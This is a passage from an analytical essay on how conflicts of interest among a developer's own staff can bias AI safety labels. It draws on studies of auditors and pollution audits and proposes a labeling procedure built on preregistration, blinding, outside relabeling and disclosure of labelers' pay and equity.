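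The two explanations have much the same consequence for a reader of safety results, because a developer's choice of tests can make its model look safer even if every label is correct. Blinding cannot fix this, since sponsored trials had more favorable results despite being better blinded. Someone other than the developer would have to choose some of the tests. The size of the effect in medicine does not apply to AI safety results, because a drug trial usually tests whether a product works better than something else, while a developer usually publishes its own model's failure rate.

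### Paying people to be accurate

A company might try to overcome a conflict of interest by rewarding labelers for accuracy. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether people can set aside a loyalty when they have good reason to.

The first study used 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five invented cases in which a company proposed a debatable accounting treatment. The researchers told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the rest to imagine that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The auditors earned nothing by approving and never met a client, so merely imagining whom they worked for seems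 to have been enough to influence their judgment.

In the second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four. Two played the buyer and seller of a company, and the other two were their agents. After advising their side, the agents privately gave the researchers their own estimates of the company's value. The researchers promised $3 to any agent whose estimate came within $3 million of a valuation by a panel of professors. The professors had valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million.

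The agents seem to have believed their own estimates. They knew that their role had influenced them, but not how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by an average of $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. When the researchers offered a bet with a larger prize for a closer estimate, agents with accurate estimates were no more likely to take it than those with inaccurate ones.

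Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their side's gains, and some the chance of future business. These arrangements made no clear difference to the private estimates, and agents on a flat fee were biased too. In the third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, but some chatted with the person they represented first and others never met them. Sellers' agents again gave higher estimates than buyers' agents, at $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million. Agents who never met the person they represented seemed less biased, but that difference could be due to chance. Each experiment had only 56 agents divided among six conditions, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay or friendship.

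*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing. The experiments support the National Academies committee's view that a secondary interest can influence people without their knowledge. They also suggest that paying labelers a flat fee, or telling them to be objective, will not remove a bias that comes from being on the developer's side.

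The experiments probably exaggerate the problem for an ordinary labeler. The agents had just advised one side of a sale, whereas a contractor who reads anonymous replies has not argued for anything. Employees who helped build a model, or who told executives that it was ready for release, are more like the agents. A company could reduce this risk by keeping those employees from labeling that model's evaluation data, whether or not they have a financial stake in it. The $3 reward was also small. A larger one might have made people think harder, but they would still have trouble correcting a bias they could not see.

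### When disclosure makes advice worse

Much of current practice in AI evaluation, including the AEF-1 checklist, relies on disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether people can protect themselves once they know about an adviser's conflict of interest. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the participant guessed high. These advisers exaggerated the value, and they exaggerated more when participants knew about the incentive. Participants who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than those of participants who didn't know.

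One possible reason is that advisers inflated their estimates because they expected participants to discount them. They may also have felt free to exaggerate because the participants had been warned. Cain's dissertation on the shortcomings of disclosure examines these processes and considers which kinds of organization might make the problem better or worse.

The same thing could happen with a published failure rate. Suppose the true rate is 4%, and labelers with a stake in the company report 3%. A reader who trusts that figure is off by one percentage point. If the company discloses the stake and the labelers become more lenient as a result, they might report 2%. A more skeptical reader who adjusts that up to 2.5% is still off by 1.5 points.

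This is less likely among safety labelers than among the advisers in the jar-of-coins experiment, because labelers do not advise readers directly and may not know what the company discloses about them. The executives who choose and describe the results are in a position more like that of the advisers. Readers of a safety report have the same difficulty as the people who received advice in the experiment, because they cannot work out how far to adjust the reported number just from knowing that some labelers own shares.

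Openness about methods does not seem to make sponsored research less favorable to the sponsor either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. Results favored the sponsor in 90% of trials with a full protocol available and 84% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Disclosure is still useful, partly because it helps researchers even if individual readers can't use it. Researchers were able to compare thousands of sponsored and independent trials because most trial reports name their funders. If AI developers stated who labeled each dataset and what stake the labelers had, researchers could compare safety results in the same way.

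### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. An auditor could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently were not taking all the measurements.

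With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
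- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Under that system, auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would look acceptable without looking too good. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit:

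| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 73% | 19% |
| **New system** | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, and the second row of the table shows the remaining gap.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement was not due to better auditors.

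About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants in the new system than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This pattern makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders.

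Duflo and colleagues cannot say which part of the new system produced its results, because every plant in it received all the changes and there were too few plants to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. An auditor who receives a flat fee still has a reason to be lenient if the factory decides whether to hire them again, and an auditor assigned at random can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings. The researchers did find some evidence about individual parts. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors under the old system became more accurate after the colleges had checked one of their plants. But the researchers had not randomized either change, so something else may have caused the jump and the improved accuracy.

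### What would work for safety labels

The strongest lesson from Gujarat for AI is that it matters who hires the evaluator. The old system had qualified auditors, limits on repeat business and severe penalties on paper, but it still produced false reports while factories chose and paid their auditors. AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators too. The experiment supports the case for pooled funding and random assignment, though the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. It did not test whether companies would accept a levy or find ways to influence the fund's manager. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to choose from, while far fewer organizations can test an advanced AI model.

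Paying for accuracy would be harder in AI labeling than in pollution audits. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney and get close to the true answer, but a second labeler can only give another opinion. A bonus for matching that opinion would reward conformity, as GlobalLogic's 97% target may have done. Bonuses may also do less against bias that people don't recognize in themselves. Many of Gujarat's auditors were inventing numbers and could stop when honesty paid better. The agents in Moore's experiments believed their biased estimates, which may be why a reward for accuracy did not help. Nobody has shown that AI companies' labelers invent labels, so any bias is more likely to resemble the agents'.

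Rechecking a sample is the remedy that best applies to safety labels, but the sample needs to be large. Under Gujarat's old system, a check of 100 readings would have found about 29 false ones, enough to make the problem obvious. A bias like the one in the medical trials might change only 3 labels in 100, while honest assessors disagree on perhaps 22. Chance alone would often make those disagreements lean one way by 4 or 5 labels. To distinguish a 3% lean from chance, an evaluator would need about 1,000 items labeled by both the original labelers and blinded ones. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using a blinded subsample to vouch for unblinded assessments, because such checks have too little statistical power. A developer that rechecked 100 labels and found no significant bias could still have a bias large enough to change its published rate.

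## A labeling procedure that limits conflicts of interest

With the six-step procedure below, a developer can keep its own staff as labelers and still limit how much their interests affect a published safety figure. Evidence from clinical trials and pollution audits supports hiding names and assigning evaluators at random, and most of the other steps address faults in the AI cases. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on safety labels.

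1. Write the labeling guidelines and the pass mark before anyone sees results.
2. Mix in replies from a rival's model and hide which model wrote each one.
3. Have outsiders relabel a random sample.
4. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance.
5. Ask all labelers to recheck their answers, or none of them.
6. Publish the individual labels, with each labeler's employer, basis of pay and equity.

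### Rules before results

Once a team knows its model's score, it can usually find a defensible reason to change the rules. Suppose a company plans to release a model only if no more than 5% of its replies are unsafe, and the first count is 5.5%. Someone points out that several of the unsafe replies, like the padlock reply, contain information that any library has. The company decides to permit such information, and the rate falls to 4.8%. The change may be right, but nobody can tell whether the company would have made it if the first count had been 3%.

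The company can remove this doubt through preregistration, which means depositing a dated copy of the guidelines, the pass mark and the planned calculations with a public registry or an outside evaluator. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations. Under its definition, evaluators approve their experiments before they start setting up the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, preregistered a plan for two people to validate its gold labels and later listed its departures from that plan. The researchers registered the plan before posting the paper, but in a safety evaluation, registration should come before the first result.

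The plan should also specify the format of the test in advance, because the format can determine the result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which two OpenAI models both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later required models to identify every correct answer, the newer model scored 44% and the older one 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the stricter format after OpenAI's report, so there is no sign that OpenAI chose the easier format to hide an improvement, but a company that had both sets of scores could choose the format for that reason.

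A plan should also state the claim that the labels will support. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that finding errors planted in a laboratory protocol does not show that a model can help someone rescue a failed experiment. If a company writes down the narrow claim in advance, readers will notice when it announces a broader one.

Guidelines written without looking at any replies will have gaps, so the company should draft them using a pilot set, invite comments from outsiders and from groups that the replies could harm, and then freeze them. The International Network recommends a similar separation for test prompts. As a rule of thumb, evaluators adjust the prompts on 70% to 80% of the items and don't look at the rest until the final run.

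Evaluation thresholds sometimes have to change between models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, for example, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A company that changes a threshold can report its model's result under both the old and the new one, so readers can see whether the change affected the verdict.

### Hiding which model wrote each reply

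Labelers should read replies to the same prompts from the company's model and a rival model, mixed in random order. Someone outside the labeling team should first remove names and distinctive formatting.

Some staff will recognize their model's style even when its name is hidden. After the labeling, the company can show them a sample of the replies again, ask which model wrote each one, and publish how often they were right. With two models and equal numbers of replies, a score near 50% would mean that staff could not tell the models apart. If staff were right 85% of the time, readers should treat the labels as unblinded.

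### Relabeling a random sample

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company's staff label 1,000 of its model's replies and mark 40 unsafe, a rate of 4%. An outside evaluator takes those 40 and draws 240 at random from the other 960. The evaluator shuffles them together and gives them to outside labelers, who can't see the staff's labels. The outside labelers confirm 36 of the 40 as unsafe and find 6 unsafe replies among the 240.

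The 240 are a quarter of the replies that staff had passed, so each unsafe reply in the sample stands for four:

6 ÷ 240 × 960 = 24 unsafe replies that staff missed

36 + 24 = 60 unsafe replies in total

60 ÷ 1,000 = 6%

The estimate therefore rises from 4% to 6%. Only the 24 is subject to sampling error, because the outsiders read all of the other 40. Its standard error, which measures how far an estimate like this typically misses, is

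960 × √(0.025 × 0.975 ÷ 240) × √(1 − 240 ÷ 960) ≈ 8.4 replies.

Here 0.025 is the share of the sample that outsiders marked unsafe. The last factor reduces the error because they read a quarter of the whole group. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 16 replies, in each direction, giving 44 to 76 unsafe replies, or roughly 4.4% to 7.6%. This approximation is crude with only 6 unsafe replies in the sample, and an exact calculation gives about 4.7% to 8.3%. The staff's 4% lies below both ranges, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

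A pass mark of 5% would lie inside both ranges, so the company could not say with confidence whether its model had passed. The plan should state what happens then. For example, it might require outsiders to relabel another 240 replies. If they found 6 more unsafe replies, the range calculated with the shortcut would narrow to about 5.1% to 6.9%, and the model would fail.

The 6% figure is an estimate of what outsiders would have reported, and outsiders can be wrong. The outsiders should have no shares in the company or its rivals and no prospect of future work that depends on the result. An outside body should assign them, at random if enough qualified people are available. They should learn the guidelines from the written text rather than from the staff's corrections, which could pass on any bias the staff had.

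An evaluator can use much the same calculation when an automated grader did the initial labeling. The International Network suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct an estimate based on a much larger set of automated labels.

### Disagreements and second thoughts

In this example, staff and outsiders disagree about 10 of the 280 replies. Only staff marked 4 of these unsafe, and only outsiders marked the other 6 unsafe. The plan should specify who decides such cases. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, warn that a majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent and that a single decision maker can have too much influence. One reasonable rule would send each disputed reply to three people chosen at random from a panel of non-employees. They would vote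 without knowing which group gave which label, and the company would publish the votes along with the rates before and after adjudication.

Adjudicators should not drop the replies they can't agree on. In a sample passage that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate good reporting, graders exclude 7% of replies this way. That may do little harm in a test of knowledge, but it could badly distort a failure rate. Suppose 60 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and adjudicators can't agree on 70 replies, including 30 of the unsafe ones. Dropping all 70 leaves 30 unsafe replies out of 930, so the measured failure rate falls from 6% to 3.2%.

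A company may also discover that some labelers misread the instructions. If it wants to ask them again, it should ask every labeler again. If the outsiders in the example had reread only the 40 replies that staff marked unsafe, the rate could not have risen, and would have fallen to 3.6%. The relabeling sample does include every reply that staff marked unsafe and only a quarter of the rest, but the calculation corrects for this by counting each newly found unsafe reply four times.

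### What to publish

The company should publish one row for each label, with code numbers for the reply and the labeler. Each row should also give the labeler's employer, basis of pay (salary, hourly wage, fee per item or bonus) and equity in broad bands. Readers could then calculate Cohen's kappa and look for patterns that can't be seen in a single percentage. For example, if employees with the most equity marked 3% of replies unsafe and employees with none marked 5% of the same replies unsafe, the company would need to explain the difference. The difference might have an innocent cause, because employees with more equity are often more senior and may have had different training.

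In a small team, these details could identify people, so the company can give the full table to an outside evaluator and publish a version with wider bands.

### Telling a conflict of interest from a difference of outlook

The gap between 4% and 6% does not prove that a stake in the company influenced the staff. They may have a different outlook from the outsiders because of their backgrounds or training. But an outlook should affect their labels for any company's model, while a stake gives them a reason to go easy only on their own. Comparing the gap on the two models helps to separate the explanations. These figures are also invented:

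| | Company's own model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | 4% | 7% |
| **Outsiders** | 6% | 7.5% |
| **Gap** | 2 points | 0.5 points |

If outlook accounts for 0.5 points on the rival's model, it should account for about the same on the company's own. That leaves 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points that outlook does not explain.

This calculation assumes that outlook adds the same number of points to both gaps, but outlook might multiply the rates instead. Outsiders labeled 7.5% of the rival's replies unsafe and staff labeled 7%, a ratio of about 1.07. The same ratio would raise the staff's 4% to about 4.3%, leaving 1.7 points unexplained.

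The calculation also depends on the two models failing in similar ways. If the company's model often refuses and then helps anyway, while the rival's fails more obviously, staff and outsiders might disagree more about the company's model simply because its failures are harder to judge. Comparing the models within each type of failure would reduce this problem.

Staff may also want the rival to look bad. If outlook really accounts for 1 point on each model, staff were 1 point too lenient toward their own model and half a point too harsh toward the rival's. The 1.5 points would still measure total favoritism, but not how much of it was leniency toward their own model.

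Finally, staff can favor their own model only if they recognize it. If they could not tell the models apart, the 1.5 points must come from something else, such as guidelines that happen to suit the company's model. Staff who could recognize it may have liked a familiar style that they had helped to create, even if they owned no shares. Comparing employees who hold equity with colleagues in similar jobs who don't would help to separate the effect of equity from that of familiarity.

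Chance could also explain the 1.5 points. If outsiders checked the rival's replies in the same way and again confirmed nine-tenths of the staff's unsafe labels, the 95% range for that figure would run from about −0.5 to 3.5. Even if outsiders relabeled all 1,000 replies from each model, the range for such prompts in general would be about 0.2 to 2.8. A single test will therefore seldom be conclusive, but a company that repeated the comparison for every release could combine the results.

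### Redesigning the survey of 16 employees

These rules would have changed most of Anthropic's February 2026 survey about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR recommended some of the same changes, including a larger sample and finer answer options.

Before sending the survey, Anthropic would register the question, the cutoff and a rule that blank answers stay blank. Respondents would write in a percentage instead of choosing "unlikely". The cutoff might be, for example, that the company cannot rule out the ability if the average answer exceeds 5%, or if more than two people answer above 25%. Any cutoff registered in advance would have prevented a later argument about how many "likely" answers were too many.

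Anthropic would draw respondents at random from technical staff who had used the model for some minimum time. Even if all 16 respondents answered "no", up to about 17% of staff could plausibly disagree. To lower that figure to 5%, Anthropic would need about 59 respondents, all answering "no" (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05).

Employees will know which model they are rating because they use it every day, but the questionnaire can omit which safety level depends on their answers and what the company expects. Anthropic could also add a blinded task, collecting finished work on the same research problems from Opus 4.6, a rival's model and newly hired researchers, removing the names, and asking staff whether each piece is good enough for an entry-level job. A sample passage in McCaslin and colleagues' standard describes a similar setup, in which graders do not know whether a model or a person wrote an answer.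 The blinded task would not test whether a model could manage weeks of loosely defined work, so it could only supplement the survey.

Outside researchers with similar experience and no Anthropic equity would answer the same questions and judge the same work. In February they could not have known the model as well as staff did. That familiarity has become easier to arrange since October, when Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its employees'.

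An interviewer who did not work for Anthropic would put any follow-up questions to all respondents in the same wording. The company would publish the answers from before and after the follow-up, linking each person's answers across questions. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), a newsletter that quotes the model's system card, gives a median productivity gain of 100% and a mean of 152%, but these figures don't show whether anyone combined a very large gain with an "unlikely" answer. Because 16 people would be easy to identify, METR could hold the details of their equity and report only whether the answers varied with it.

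Even then the survey would record opinions, and METR also advised Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning of AI progress.

### How current guidance compares

Existing guidance covers parts of this procedure. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol for planning, registering and reporting an AI evaluation. The table compares PREP-Eval with STREAM and the International Network's guidance.

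| | PREP-Eval | STREAM | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules before results** | Evaluators file a time-stamped plan and explain departures from it | Reports say whether score thresholds came before or after the test | Preregistration is best practice |
| **Rival replies and hidden names** | No specific rule | Reports say whether grading was blinded | Same criteria and graders for every model |
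| **Outsiders relabel a sample** | No specific rule | Reports say whether anyone validated an automated grader | Evaluators check automated graders against human labels |
| **Fixed rule for disagreements** | Evaluators settle the labeling setup after registration | Reports explain how graders resolved disagreements | Evaluators may measure agreement between several graders |
| **Recheck all or none** | Evaluators inspect unusual results | No specific rule | Evaluators read failed and odd runs in particular |
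| **Labels and labelers' interests** | Evaluators submit a final report | Reports give graders' number, qualifications, affiliations and recruitment | Evaluators keep full logs |

PREP-Eval covers preregistration most thoroughly. But evaluators register their plan in the third phase and decide the labeling setup in the fourth, so a company could follow the protocol and still change its labeling guidelines after registration, as long as it documented the change. Including the frozen guidelines in the registration would close this gap.

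STREAM comes closest to requiring disclosure of the labelers' interests. A sample passage mentions that the graders have no ongoing conflicts of interest, but the requirement covers only their institutional affiliation. A company could meet it by stating that the graders were employees, without mentioning their shares in the company. McCaslin and colleagues also limit the standard to the quality of reporting, so a report can receive a full score for openly describing a poor test.

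The International Network's guidance mostly covers automated tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of how models tend to behave, adversarial tests of their safeguards, and assessments that need expert judgment, which together cover most of the safety labels discussed so far. Its advice to look closely at failed runs makes sense for capability tests, because a model may have failed for a trivial reason and be more dangerous than its score suggests. In a test of harmful replies, reviewing only the failures would favor the company, because the review could reduce the number of failures but not increase it.

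Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) offers advice on designing, running and reporting evaluations. It acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that the model scored better on tests someone built. A separate set of criteria from Anthropic covers part of the relabeling step. It tells researchers to calibrate automated graders against expert labels, report the agreement, consider using a grader model other than those being tested, and read some of the transcripts themselves. These criteria don't prevent the experts from being the developer's own staff.

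None of the standards in the table requires a company to publish its labelers' pay or equity. AEF-1 covers financial ties, but it applies to outside evaluators, not to a developer's own labelers.

Companies don't yet fully meet the existing standards. Reed and colleagues compared three model reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with STREAM. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, but none included a concrete description of what result would have disproved its conclusions. Reed and colleagues followed some of the procedure's steps themselves. For most tests, two of them independently graded the report and wrote down their reasons, then all three discussed disagreements and voted on the few that remained. Afterward, they invited each company to object to its grades. This can catch errors, but companies have little reason to challenge a grade that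 is too generous.

### Cost, secrecy, hazardous content and expertise

The relabeling step doesn't have to be expensive. If three outsiders each spent 8 minutes on each of the 280 replies, they would need 112 hours in total. At a hypothetical rate of $60 an hour, that would cost $6,720. Checking a rival's replies as well would roughly double the cost and give staff another 1,000 replies to label. Tests that take experts days to grade would cost far more.

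*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry association, notes that outside assessors commonly save money by repeating only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The last two criteria are sensible, but the first is riskier, because a developer that expects its model to be safe will be more surprised by bad results than by good ones, and so may recheck mostly the bad ones. A company could avoid this by registering a rule in advance, such as repeating every test that scores within two points of the pass mark and a random tenth of the others.

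The Frontier Model Forum also warns that replication can expose proprietary information. Labelers, however, need only the prompts, replies and guidelines, not the model's weights or training data. If the replies themselves are confidential, outsiders can read them on the company's premises. Anthropic describes a similar approach to secrecy more broadly. It says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies don't give their findings much weight. For labels, the registered plan could address the last problem by stating that the outsiders' rate, not the staff's, determines whether the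 model passes.

For dangerous content, such as instructions for making a pathogen, vetted specialists should do the relabeling, and the company should publish the labels without the text. STREAM has a useful provision that lets a company leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

The loss of expertise is a more serious objection. Frontier Model Forum members point out that internal teams know their systems well, while few outsiders combine skill in testing models with deep subject knowledge. The procedure keeps the staff's knowledge, because staff label everything first and can explain their reasoning to the adjudicators in writing. On some subjects, outsiders know more. The Forum says that companies most often bring in assessors for specialized knowledge that AI developers may lack,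 for example in biosecurity. If the only people who can judge a reply all work for the developer, the company should still publish their labels and interests, and say that nobody independent has checked the labels.

### A cheaper version for low-stakes labels

Companies don't use most labels to decide whether to release a model. A team that tests weekly whether a chatbot has become ruder, for example, doesn't need a registry or a panel of adjudicators. It can save the guidelines and pass mark in a dated file, remove the model names, and mix in replies from last week's version. A colleague who did not work on the model can then relabel every reply marked rude and 100 of the other replies, chosen at random. The team should keep the individual labels and record who gave each one and how the company pays that person.

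This version is much weaker. The colleague works for the same company, so the check can catch carelessness and personal leniency but not a bias that all employees share. It also can't rule out a low error rate. If the colleague finds no rude replies among the 100, as many as 3% of the replies that passed could still be rude (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). That rate is tolerable for rudeness but far too high for advice on suicide. If the company wants to publish the figure or use it to justify a release, the team should switch to the full procedure and collect new labels, because by then everyone will have seen the old results.
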